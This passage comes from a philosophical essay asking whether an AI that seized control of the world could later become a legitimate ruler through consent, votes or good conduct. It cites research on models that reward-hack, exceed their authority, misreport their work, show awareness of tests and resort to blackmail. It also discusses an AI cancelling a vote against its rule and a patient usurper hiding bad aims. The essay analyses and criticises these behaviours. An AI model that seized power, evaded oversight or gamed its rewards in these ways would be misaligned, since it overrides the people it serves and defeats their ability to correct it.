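Fiji's judges could apply their test because the interim government had left them in office, appealed to them, and promised to work for a return to constitutional rule if it lost. Dziedzic reports that the interim government largely accepted the ruling. But the elected government did not return to office. The president dissolved parliament, and the interim prime minister won the election that followed.

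Bainimarama overthrew that prime minister in 2006. On 9 April 2009, in *Qarase v Bainimarama*, the same court held that Bainimarama's government was unlawful. The next day the president annulled the constitution and dismissed every judge in the country.

An AI that controlled the world could do the same, but by year 30 it might not need to, because most judges from before the takeover would have retired or died and the AI would have appointed or trained their successors. No court would be beyond its reach in the way that the Privy Council was beyond Smith's. Even honest judges might have to rely on the AI for evidence about what people think.

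In those circumstances the Fijian test fails at its first step, because putting the burden of proof on a ruler achieves nothing unless somebody is free to find that the ruler has not met it. Citizens could still use the test's conditions to form their own opinion of the AI, but a court judgment in its favour would add little to that. They would learn more from a judgment against the AI, if it then obeyed.

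The AI would have had its best chance of an independent ruling in its first year, when the old courts were still sitting. Fiji's interim government had held power for only about seven months when the court heard its appeal, and an AI that went to court that early would almost certainly have lost.

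## Whether people can consent to a ruler they cannot leave, resist or remove

Judges in these cases inferred acceptance from what people said and did, but people under a strong ruler often say and do very little. John Locke thought that very little could be enough for consent. In section 119 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he described tacit consent, which people give by their conduct or silence. Anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a government's territory, he wrote, consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This applies to someone who takes lodgings for a week or travels on the highway, and ultimately to anyone within the territory.

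By that standard, everyone on Earth consented to the governing AI as soon as it began to rule. But Locke assumed that people could withdraw their consent by leaving. Someone who gave up his property was free to join another commonwealth, or to start one with others on any land they found "free and unpossessed". Under the AI there is no other commonwealth to join and no land beyond its reach. Locke also did not think that living quietly under a society's laws makes someone a member of it. He compared it to staying with a family, where a guest must follow the rules of the house without belonging to it. Tacit consent would therefore make people the AI's guests at most.

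### Hume's ship

David Hume thought that even the ordinary freedom to leave a country was mostly imaginary. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot freely choose to move abroad. Hume says that treating the peasant's staying as consent to his government is like saying that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

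People who cannot leave an AI's rule do not choose to stay under it, however well it governs and however comfortably they live, so their staying is not evidence of consent. Many will not have chosen to enter it either, since after 30 years everyone under 30 will have been born under it.

Hume also denies that people consent by their silence when they do not think the matter is up to them. He imagines a usurper who banishes the lawful prince and keeps his troops so well disciplined that nobody complains for ten or twelve years. When the prince returns with an army, the people cheer. Their earlier silence could not have shown what they wanted. Hume also notes that even a usurper's own agents may each wish for his fall without knowing that the others do. An AI that talked privately with everyone might know exactly how many people wanted it gone, while each of them thought she was alone.

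Hume still allows that usurpers can gain authority. He calls consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thinks it has hardly ever existed, and he bases the duty of allegiance on society's need for order. A defender of the AI could therefore accept his point about the ship and reply that passengers should obey a good captain anyway. But the defender would then have to show that good rule is enough, without claiming that the passengers consented.

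### When silence counts

Silence can be genuine consent in the right setting. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives the example of a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed and now have to come on Tuesday. He thinks silence has this force only under five conditions:

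1. People know that the situation calls for them to consent or refuse.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have terrible consequences for them.

The chairman would break the fourth condition if members could object only by doing a back handspring, and the fifth if he had objectors imprisoned. He would not break either merely because some members felt nervous about speaking to him.

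Thirty years of quiet life under the AI do not meet the first three conditions, because the AI never asked for consent. (Most existing states have never asked either, which is why Simmons thinks so few people have consented to them.) But the AI could easily meet them by announcing that it wanted everyone's consent and giving people until the end of the year to object. If it also provided a button for objecting, it would meet the fourth condition.

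The fifth condition depends on what happens to the people who press the button. If they lose the electricity and medicine that the AI supplies, their neighbours' silence is worthless as consent. But suppose nothing happens to them, and the AI keeps governing them exactly as before. All five conditions then seem to hold, yet the silence still looks worthless, because objecting made no difference. Simmons did not need to require that objections have an effect, since a chairman who hears objections presumably keeps the meeting on Thursday. For a ruler that nobody can remove, we have to add the condition that objecting must change something.

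Ordinary states can at least let objectors leave, an option that people under the AI do not have. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who disliked them could have taken his property elsewhere, so by staying he agreed to obey. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thinks that staying is a form of consent when the choice is clear, however unpleasant the alternative. Simmons answers that most people treasure their home, family and friends, which they cannot take with them, so leaving may be a small disaster.

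The 90 per cent who voted yes did more than stay silent, but voting may not be consent, even when nobody is under threat. The political theorist John Plamenatz claimed that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. If so, the tenth who voted against the AI consented to it by turning up. Simmons thinks Plamenatz confused approving of a ruler, which is an attitude, with consenting, which is an act that gives the ruler a right. People can do either without the other. An outlaw may detest a government he once consented to, and a voter may like the AI without meaning to give it a right to rule. So for a yes vote to count as consent, the ballot would have to state plainly that voting yes authorises the AI to rule the voter.

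In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. He thinks people expressly consent mainly by seeking to vote. The presumption makes sense where people who objected would probably have shown it, but under the AI they might have seen no point in doing so. It would also be strange to say that a woman who registered to vote the AI out had consented to its rule, when at most she had accepted her fellow voters as a community.

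One of Simmons's arguments does help the AI's case. John Rawls compared consent to an unjust regime to an extorted promise. Simmons replies that a villain's bad character does not cancel the promises people freely make to him, unless they promise to help with his villainy. By the same reasoning, the AI's wrongful founding does not by itself make consent impossible in year 30, but the AI's power over voters at the time of the vote would invalidate their consent.

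### Approval that the ruler produced

Even if voters had nothing to fear and an effective way to refuse, the AI might have produced the opinions they expressed. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, holds that a state owes a justification to everyone it coerces if it also claims that they would be wrong to fight back. Without one, it is in effect at war with them, as Sparta openly was with its enslaved helots. But people's acceptance of the justification does not count if they accept it only because of the state's coercive power. Williams calls this the critical theory principle, and it extends what he treats as an axiom, that might does not make right. If force cannot justify a ruler's power, then agreement that the ruler has drilled into people cannot justify it either.

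He gave a reason for this in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, which *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) quotes. Someone who discovers that she accepts a moral claim only because of somebody's power has no reason to go on accepting it. Suppose a woman born in year 5 believes the AI has a right to rule because it wrote her schoolbooks and she has never met a contrary argument. When she learns this, she loses her grounds for the belief, though she need not conclude that it is false.

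One way to apply the principle is to ask whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. Newey understands Williams this way in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*. The question has a clear meaning for somebody who was 40 at the takeover, but hardly does for the woman born in year 5, because if the AI had never governed her, she would have had different teachers and friends, and perhaps different opinions about nearly everything.

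### Sour grapes

The AI could have this effect on people without trying to indoctrinate them. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox thinks he loses nothing by going without the grapes, but only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster describes this adjustment as an unconscious response to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

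A woman who sat on her town council before the takeover might decide by year 10 that politics had always been tedious. She would be sincere, and nobody would have lied to her. Elster points out in *Sour Grapes* that if people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied with whatever anyone did to them. A mediocre AI could then expect the same 90 per cent approval as a good one. But revolutions show that people adapt only up to a point, so the vote would still be some evidence of how well the AI had ruled.

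It is harder to say whether Williams's principle rules out the former councillor's approval because, as Williams admits, it is difficult to decide what counts as acceptance "produced by" coercive power. The AI did not try to change her mind, but it changed because nobody could remove the AI. That seems a good enough reason to discount her view on whether people need a way to remove it, though her opinion of its hospitals may be sound.

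The fable of the sour grapes fits her better than it fits the young. People born under the AI never experienced the alternative or had it within reach, so they had no wish for it to give up.

### Every state educates its citizens

France makes children attend school, where it teaches them to value the Republic. If acceptance never counts when the state helped to produce it, then hardly any French citizen's acceptance counts, and the principle does not distinguish France from the AI.

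Aytac also thinks the principle excludes too much. Some people may accept a state because its power over others has become part of their identity. The state has not coerced them, but the principle still discounts their acceptance. He would exclude only acceptance that comes from domination, including subtle coercion. On his version, someone who supported the AI because they were proud that it had disarmed a hated neighbouring country might count as accepting it. French schooling would still be a problem, because indoctrination through compulsory schools depends on a threat to take children from parents who refuse to send them.

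A better reply relies on the word "sole" in Williams's earlier statement. A French pupil also hears from her parents, foreign newspapers and political parties that want to rewrite the curriculum, and she may one day vote for one of those parties. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. French citizens and their governments influence each other, whereas the AI could shape what people think without their having any influence on what it thinks. This is a difference of degree, and North Korea is much closer to the AI than France is.

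Lazar also argues that reasonably competent people must be able to work out whether their rulers govern them legitimately, so rulers owe them explanations. He observes that companies keep many AI systems secret, that the systems are often too complex for any one person to follow, and that even experts struggle to interpret the models inside them. If nobody could tell whether a governing AI's explanations were true, however clear they were, people who approved of them would be relying on trust, which the AI might have won through explanations they couldn't verify either.

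### What people hide

Some people only pretend to approve of their ruler. Political scientists try to measure this pretence with list experiments, in which they randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see the names of, say, three politicians and report only how many they support. People in the second group do the same with a list that also includes the ruler. The interviewer cannot tell whether someone in the second group supports the ruler unless that person supports everyone on the list or no one. If people in the first group support 1.1 politicians on average and people in the second support 1.9, the difference of 0.8 implies that about 80 per cent support the ruler.

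Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015 (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017). They estimated from the lists that about 80 per cent of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten percentage points of the result from direct questions. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found a much wider gap in China. Over 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the estimate from the lists was between 50 and 70 per cent. An approval rating of 90 per cent may therefore be close to the truth, or it may overstate support by 20 percentage points or more.

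List experiments have errors of their own. When Frye's team repeated theirs between late 2020 and mid-2022, Putin appeared to be 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls suggested. But test lists with a harmless extra item also gave figures that were too low, probably because people undercount when a list is longer. The team concluded that Putin's true support was much more uncertain than direct questions suggest. The same error could explain part of the Chinese gap. Carter, Carter and Schick, however, treat their estimates of support as an upper limit, since some respondents may be too frightened to trust even a list.

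That fear would be reasonable under the AI. A list hides a person's opinion from an interviewer who knows nothing else about her, but an AI that had handled her messages for thirty years could probably guess it. List experiments also detect only insincerity. Most of the Russians who supported Putin in 2015 seem to have meant it, but the state dominated television news, and a list experiment cannot show what they would have thought if they had watched something else.

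### How far an AI can change people's minds

Unlike a television station, an AI can argue with each person separately. Lazar notes that language models with built-in opinions have already shifted the beliefs of people who use them. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured this kind of effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 19 language models tried to change the minds of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive version moved people about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and about 26 points if they had disagreed to begin with.

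Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The results do not show that an AI could talk 90 per cent of the world into accepting it, because the conversations were short, nobody argued the other side, and people may hold their views about who should rule them more firmly than their views about a particular policy. But the models in the study were far less capable than an AI that could run the world, and they had minutes rather than thirty years to persuade people.

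But persuasion is not coercion, and someone the AI convinces with good evidence has a good reason for her view. Williams allows that the power to justify may be a kind of power, but he adds that it is more than that. However, if the AI's control of the world stops other people from answering it, or if it wins the argument with claims that nobody can check, the force that needs justifying has helped to produce the agreement.

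### Forgiving, thanking and putting up with it

Suppose a surgeon operates on a sleeping man's left knee without having asked him. When he wakes up, he may forgive her, thank her because the knee is much better, or put up with what she did because nobody can undo it. None of these responses gives her permission to operate on his other knee. If he had signed a consent form beforehand, she would have had the right to operate, but only on the knee he had named.

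Nobody consented to the AI's rule before it began in year 0, but in year 30 people could still consent to what comes next, on whatever terms the ballot stated. They could also forgive the AI, which would mean giving up resentment of the takeover and perhaps claims to compensation. But forgiveness would not settle what the AI may do in future. People can forgive only wrongs against themselves, so nobody can forgive the AI on behalf of anyone who died resisting it.

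Gratitude can be mistaken for consent. Hume writes that people all over the Roman world were extremely grateful to Augustus for the authority he had established by violence, and just as ready to submit to the successor he named in his will. That successor was Tiberius, and Hume notes that under him it was a crime for a Roman knight to try to escape to the Parthians. People who thanked the AI by giving it permanent power would run a similar risk with its next version.

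Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with the debts people may owe for benefits such as roads and police. Someone who joins a baseball game may likewise have to accept the umpire's decisions without ever having agreed to. Any such duty comes from fairness or gratitude instead of consent. The comparison is imperfect because the player chose to join the game, while people under a ruler they cannot leave may not have chosen to be governed.

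Someone who accepts the AI for lack of an alternative is like Hume's passenger, who follows the captain's orders because the ship might sink if everyone ignored them. She has a good reason to obey until the ship reaches land, but that reason gives the captain no lasting right over her.

Of these responses, only free consent to the AI's future rule could give it the right to rule. The others may be appropriate, but people could express gratitude to the AI, for example, without giving it that right. Those who think good rule is enough would say the AI already has the right to rule, whatever people answer.

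### What could make consent real

People could protect the counting of votes even from a much more capable ruler. If they counted paper ballots by hand in front of observers who were free to report what they saw, the AI's intelligence would do little to help it change the totals. Secrecy would be harder to preserve, because the AI might predict how a person would vote from everything else it knew about her. Voters who suspected this might be as cautious as if they had to sign their names in an open register, as the French did in 1800.

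Places outside the AI's rule would give Hume's passenger somewhere to land. They would also let people see how others managed without the AI, as Estonians could see Finland on television. The AI could avoid the losses that Simmons describes by letting whole towns leave its rule without moving, so that nobody had to give up home and friends. But unless such places could feed and defend themselves, they would exist only with the AI's permission. A ruler that was far ahead of them could retake them, or could run its own territory so well that they emptied. That would be good evidence in the AI's favour if people left because they preferred its rule, but not if they left because it had cut off their trade.

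Information is probably the hardest thing to keep independent. People could run schools, archives and newspapers that the AI neither paid for nor edited. But a journalist might be unable to check the AI's claims about a power grid that no human engineer fully understood, and if she asked the AI for help, she would rely on the government for her facts. Weaker AI systems that people built and controlled could check some of its claims, though a more capable system might find ways to mislead them. The AI would also influence people who never spoke to it, through friends who did.

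Repeated votes, like an off switch, would let people dismiss the AI without having to see through its arguments, provided they controlled enough of its power to make a "no" effective. If voters could end the AI's rule every five years, it would be easier to believe people who said they did not want to, because they would not be rejecting something they could not have. Regular votes would also give each new generation a say, and let people change their minds once they had seen the results of a decision the AI had talked them into.

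But if an AI is persuasive enough to win any campaign, its sixth victory might be no better evidence of consent than its first. Voters would be harder to mislead if they could judge from experience as well as arguments. Regions could take turns governing themselves for a few years before they voted, with their own courts and hospitals. If people there had seen those institutions work reasonably well and still asked the AI to come back, their consent would count for far more than that of people who had never lived under any other government.

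## What the route to power reveals about an AI's values

People voting freely on a governing AI would still have to judge what sort of ruler they were approving. They could look at its conduct over thirty years and at how it came to power. An AI that wished people well would usually be more hesitant to take over the world without asking them than an AI that didn't wish them well. The takeover is therefore evidence against the AI, whether or not it was also wrong in itself.

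Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much this might matter. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that before the takeover the AI is as likely to have good values as bad ones. Given the opportunity, an AI with good values would seize power with probability 0.05, and one with bad values with probability 0.5. Out of 100 AIs of each kind, 5 with good values and 50 with bad values would seize power. Only 5 of those 55, or 9 per cent, have good values.

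Decades of good rule are weak evidence that a usurper has good values, because a patient usurper with bad values also behaves well. Suppose 5 of 55 usurpers have good values, and each of them would rule well with probability 0.95, compared with 0.5 for each of the other 50. On average, 4.75 of the 5 and 25 of the 50 would rule well. The chance that a usurper with a good record has good values is then 4.75 out of 29.75, or about 16 per cent.

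In terms of odds, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the AI's values are good by the probability of that evidence if they are good, divided by its probability if they are bad. The takeover multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the good record multiplies them by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. If half of all usurpers with bad values would rule well, even a perfect record can at most double the odds.

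### Changing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the numbers, as a few variations show.

| Change to the example | Chance of good values once in power | After decades of good rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9% | 16% |
| In an emergency, a well-meaning AI would seize power with probability 0.4 | 44% | 60% |
| The AI had a 90% chance of good values to begin with | 47% | 63% |
| A badly meaning usurper would rule well with probability only 0.05 | 9% | 66% |
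| The AI could have seized power but waited for people to appoint it | 66% | 78% |

If the AI took over to stop a nuclear war, the takeover is much weaker evidence about its values, because many well-meaning AIs would have done the same. But an emergency also gives an AI with bad values a good opportunity to seize power. If such an AI would do so with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the probability that the governing AI has good values falls from 44 per cent to 31. By year 30, people might also know about the emergency mainly from records the AI kept.

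A more serious objection is that an AI with bad values and this much power would rarely rule well, so 0.05 is a better estimate than 0.5 of the probability that it would. A politician with bad intentions hides them because she needs votes, but an AI that nobody can resist has no such need. If it had bad values, it would presumably have acted on them by year 30. Its good record would therefore be more informative because of its power, even though that power also makes it hard for people to consent to its rule.

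One reply is that the AI may not know it is safe, since it might suspect that rivals survive or that it is still being tested. Current models already show some awareness of tests, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its new model showed more signs of this than the previous one. OpenAI also notes that a model may seek approval for its own sake or as a way to gain influence later. Another reply is that a ruler with bad aims might not need to pretend. If it wanted something it could only get in a century, it could treat people well until they were in its way.

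These replies make 0.05 look too low, but 0.5 may well be too high for a ruler as secure as this one, so the record probably deserves more weight than the original example gives it. It would deserve still more if each decade were an independent test. Three such decades at the original probabilities would raise the 9 per cent to 41. But a ruler with a reason to behave well in its first decade will usually have the same reason in its third, so the later decades add much less evidence than the first.

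### Bad aims, or unwillingness to be stopped

So far the example has assumed that AIs with bad values are much more likely to seize power. Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. An agent that judges actions only by their results has a reason to take over whether its aims are good or bad, since power helps with either. He thinks that whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on how strongly it is disposed to cooperate and to respect law, property and other people's freedom.

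Davidson treats a takeover as strong evidence that developers failed to make the AI corrigible, or willing to let people correct it, but only moderate evidence that its aims are bad. Developers who failed to make the AI corrigible probably also did worse at giving it good aims, but the two problems might be separate, and corrigibility might be the harder one.

In the extreme case, AIs with good and bad aims would be equally likely to seize power. The takeover would then leave the chance of good aims at 50 per cent, and decades of good rule would raise it to 66. This helps the AI's case if good rule is all that matters, but not if people must be able to remove their ruler, because the AI has already shown that it will override them when it thinks it knows better. Even with excellent aims, such an AI might cancel a vote against its rule in year 30 for the voters' own good.

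Developers already treat keeping within authority as a standard of its own. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, although it was more capable than its predecessors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor in November. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the scrapped model would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and was not always honest about what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and making it persist when a task gets difficult. So a model may exceed its authority because it is trying hard to do what somebody asked. Exceeding the limits of an office task is very different from seizing the world, but the case supports Davidson's distinction.

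### Whose values the takeover reveals

If the developer's executives ordered the takeover, the takeover is mainly evidence about them. It also shows that the AI would help its owners seize the world if told to, which a well-meaning AI might have refused to do. But if the AI obeys every order, its actions reveal little about what it would do on its own. If the executives still control it in year 30, its good record reflects their intentions and would be a poor guide to how the AI would behave once they died or somebody else gained control.

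It matters what sort of people seize power. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks that anyone who became a global dictator would probably have worse than ideal values, because the process selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and similar traits. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, accepts that this has been true in the past but doubts that it must be true of a takeover carried out with AI, which might take less political manoeuvring and less desire to dominate people, and more technical foresight and appreciation of the long-term stakes. He also objects to comparing the dictator's values with an ideal. He has a low opinion of the average person's values and is unsure that the dictator's would be worse.

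Dai is right that skill at engineering differs from skill at plotting. But even a takeover without plotting requires someone willing to decide for everyone else without asking, and many people with the necessary skill would refuse. A strong sense of what is at stake might make someone more willing, because other people's objections seem minor by comparison. The takeover would still select for readiness to override people, even if it no longer selected for cruelty.

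MacAskill and Dai also disagree about what would happen after a dictator took power. MacAskill fears that the dictator's values would not improve, because moral progress depends partly on people having to defend their views in public. Dai expects AI persuasion to spoil public argument even without a dictator, and thinks a sufficiently wise ruler could set up new ways to make moral progress. That is possible, but only if the ruler already wants correction, and people who want correction would be less likely to take over the world.

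Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI usurper would be less bad than a human one. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AIs to be kind and honest and can monitor them far more closely. He also thinks an AI is less likely than a human to act out of revenge or sadism.

He admits that the right comparison is between the humans and the AIs that would actually take over. This counts against the AI, because people know much less about the range of values future AIs might have, and the ones that take over would come from the bad end of that range. But humans vary widely too, and he suspects that those who seize power are self-obsessed. As a consolation, he notes that many bad people mistreat others to get something, and someone who already rules a world of plenty has less to gain by it. That makes a human dictator's later good conduct more likely,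 but also weaker evidence of good character.

Davidson's case relies on AIs being as nice as the ones he knew. He says the main threat to that assumption is that developers may come to train AIs mostly on automated tasks that reward success and not kindness. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, have since tested something close to this at Anthropic. They trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, and in simulations it also took far more serious unauthorised actions whenever these might improve its score. Before this training, the model never took such actions in the same simulations.

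### Whether one violation predicts others

Judging an AI's whole character by one act, its takeover, assumes that an AI that breaks one important rule is more likely to break others. Some experimental evidence supports this assumption.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models in one bad behavior, giving users code with security holes without warning them (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

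Anthropic found a similar spread in a November 2025 study, which Jose and Stastny (2026) describe and partly repeat in *Shallow Beliefs*. The models practised programming tasks with flaws that let them earn a reward without solving the problem. Those that learned to exploit these flaws, which is known as reward hacking, also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims.

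In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of misalignment as broad but uneven across the questions researchers ask. The model Qi and colleagues trained behaved well when there was no score to win, and they found no sign that it was inclined to preserve itself or sabotage research. By analogy, a usurping AI might run hospitals honestly for decades and still be dangerous whenever something threatened its power.

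Dubiński and colleagues found such selective misbehaviour in a model they trained on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave harmful answers about 9 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In another test, they trained models on faulty code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The second round of training seemed to remove almost all the misbehaviour, but harmful answers were still about ten times as common, at 0.41 per cent, when the researchers asked for answers laid out like code.

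That is a small number, and nobody knows whether anything similar would happen to an AI that governed the world. But it suggests looking at how the AI behaves when somebody tries to stop it. Thirty years of running ports and paying pensions well might reveal little about that, because those tasks are nothing like seizing power. The vote in year 30 may be the first situation since year 0 that resembles the takeover, and the record people are relying on consists almost entirely of other things. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the company's recent models never resort to blackmail in a test where an earlier one did so up to 96 per cent of the time, but it warns that training directly on a test may not produce good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

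In these experiments, researchers trained the models to commit the first violation and then measured how the models changed. The AI in the running case, by contrast, took power because of dispositions it already had, so we have to ask what its takeover reveals about them. Both inferences rely on bad dispositions tending to go together. If the AI keeps learning from experience, a successful takeover might also make it worse by teaching it that overriding people works.

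### Why permission matters

Both studies included a comparison in which the models did the same thing with permission. Betley's team trained some models on the same faulty code, but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. In Anthropic's study, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable sharply reduced the spread to worse behavior, though they still cheated. Strictly prohibiting the cheating had the opposite effect, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

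Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), suggest that training a model to write faulty code nobody wanted pushes it to become malicious in general, because malice is the simplest explanation for that behaviour. An instruction that calls for the bad behaviour would explain it instead, so training would change the model less. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found across four settings that explicitly requesting an unwanted behaviour during training reduced how much the model learned it.

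The same reasoning applies to a takeover. You learn nothing about a locksmith's honesty when he opens your door at your request, but you learn a good deal if he opens it uninvited while you are out. Likewise, an AI that people appointed to govern did not have to be willing to override them to gain power. The AI in the running case did, even if both would issue exactly the same laws.

The permission has to exist when the AI acts. A 90 per cent vote in year 30 cannot change the evidence that the AI was willing to act without permission in year 0. This differs from the law of agency, where a principal's later approval can give an unauthorised act legal effect from the day it was done.

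An AI might sincerely explain why its takeover was justified, but the explanation would give little reassurance about what it would do next. Jose and Stastny tested a version of this by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended that opinion when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher for misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across training runs) than models that had never read the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Models that received explicit permission to cheat during the same kind of training scored about as well as models that never cheated.

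The evidence on permission is mixed. Jose and Stastny mention another attempt to repeat Anthropic's study, which found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models that had written faulty code for teaching purposes. When they worded their questions to resemble the original requests, one model gave harmful answers 7.1 per cent of the time, although another hardly did so at all. Permission reduces the spread in most of these experiments, but it doesn't guarantee good character. An AI that people appointed could still have bad values, a possibility included in the last line of the table.

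### What could outweigh the route

In the example, the chance that the AI has good values is only 16 per cent after the takeover and decades of good rule. To raise this to 90 per cent, people would need new evidence that is about 47 times as likely if the AI has good values as if it has bad ones. More years of the same conduct would not provide that evidence.

People might find evidence of an AI's values by inspecting its internals. Researchers can already read some information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that such signals appeared before a model began to cheat steadily, and predicted when the cheating would start and how severe it would be. The signals were also linked to the model's misbehaviour outside the training tasks, but this was only a correlation, and the study covered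 only programming. Such an inspection could reveal intentions that a patient AI ruler never acts on.

Present methods fall far short of the necessary standard. If an inspection passed 95 per cent of well-meaning AIs, it would have to pass no more than about 2 per cent of badly meaning ones to raise the chance of good values to 90 per cent. A January 2026 post by Anthropic is titled "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", but a patient ruler would not be overt. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary tests of behaviour hardly revealed what was wrong with their model, and call for new techniques, including ones that examine a model's internals. Even complete records can mislead. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three, and discovered a fourth only later.

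A governing AI would be harder to inspect than any of these models, because it would be more capable than its inspectors and would control much of what they used. The inspectors would need tools that the AI had not designed and access to the governing system itself, not a copy prepared for them. If the AI allowed the inspection freely, that would be only mildly encouraging, because an AI that was confident of passing would allow it whatever its values.

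The other kind of evidence would be the AI giving up power when nobody could force it to. A secure ruler can treat people well with little sacrifice, whatever its aims, but a badly meaning one needs power to achieve its aims and would lose it in a handover. Suppose, again only for illustration, that by year 30 half of the well-meaning usurpers with good records would have handed over power, and only 2 per cent of the badly meaning ones. A handover would then raise the chance that the AI has good values from 16 to 83 per cent.

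As with a vote, a handover would reveal little about the AI's values if the AI could take the power back at will or gave up only a small province. The same is true if a ruler steps down because it is about to lose power anyway, as Pinochet did. A well-meaning AI might also have good reasons to delay a handover, at least until people had learned to manage without it.

On the same numbers, failing to step down is evidence against good values. An AI with good values would still be in power in year 30 with probability 0.5, and one with bad values with probability 0.98, so finding the AI still in power roughly halves the odds that its values are good. That brings the chance of good values back to 9 per cent, where it stood just after the takeover. The AI in the running case has ruled well for thirty years, but in this example the fact that it kept power for that long cancels the evidence from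 its good rule.

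## Whether the route would still matter if the AI's values were known to be good

An AI's route to power matters partly because it is evidence of the AI's values, and that reason would disappear if there were good enough evidence from elsewhere. We can test whether any other reason remains by comparing two worlds in year 30 where nobody doubts that the AI's values are good.

In one world, every country held a free vote before the AI took office and could have stayed out. In a second world, the AI seized power. The two AIs have the same powers, policies and good values. People in both worlds can dismiss their AI equally easily, though in the second world they gained that ability only last year. Do people owe the first AI anything that they do not owe the second?

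If the AIs have the same values, it is odd that only one of them waited for permission. Perhaps the one that waited would also have seized power if the vote had gone against it, in which case its voters were less free than they thought. The comparison avoids this problem if, in the second world, the developer's executives seized power with an older system and then put the new AI in charge. The new AI is then the same in both worlds and has done nothing wrong in either, and the worlds differ only in how people came to be under its rule.

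### What a seizure does to people

Kolodny (2023), in *The Pecking Order*, argues that much political thought is really about social equality, and especially about each person's claim not to stand below anyone else. This is close to Philip Pettit's objection to domination, but Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that Kolodny, though sympathetic to the republican approach, would make subordination the evil to avoid. In *Replies*, an answer to his critics, Kolodny calls the concern with domination an unstable mixture that includes a wish to be safe from invasion. Someone could have that safety and still be another person's inferior.

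This supports the view that the route matters. Whoever seized power in the second world treated everyone else's agreement as unnecessary, and thirty years of good rule cannot undo that. Nobody treated the people of the first world that way.

It is less clear that this affects the AI's authority in year 30. By then people in both worlds have the same relation to their AI, since it has the same power over them and they can dismiss it. People in the second world have a strong complaint about the years when they could not dismiss it, but not obviously about the present. And if the AI is only a machine, being subject to it may not put anyone below anyone else, and the people who set themselves above the rest would be the executives.

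Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) discusses a case much like the two worlds. Suppose that in 2011 France had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote and rights as anyone in France. No Libyan would have lost a democratic vote, because Libya was not a democracy. Stilz still thinks the annexation would be wrong. A referendum across both countries would not make it right, since French voters would outnumber Libyans and Libya would have no separate say.

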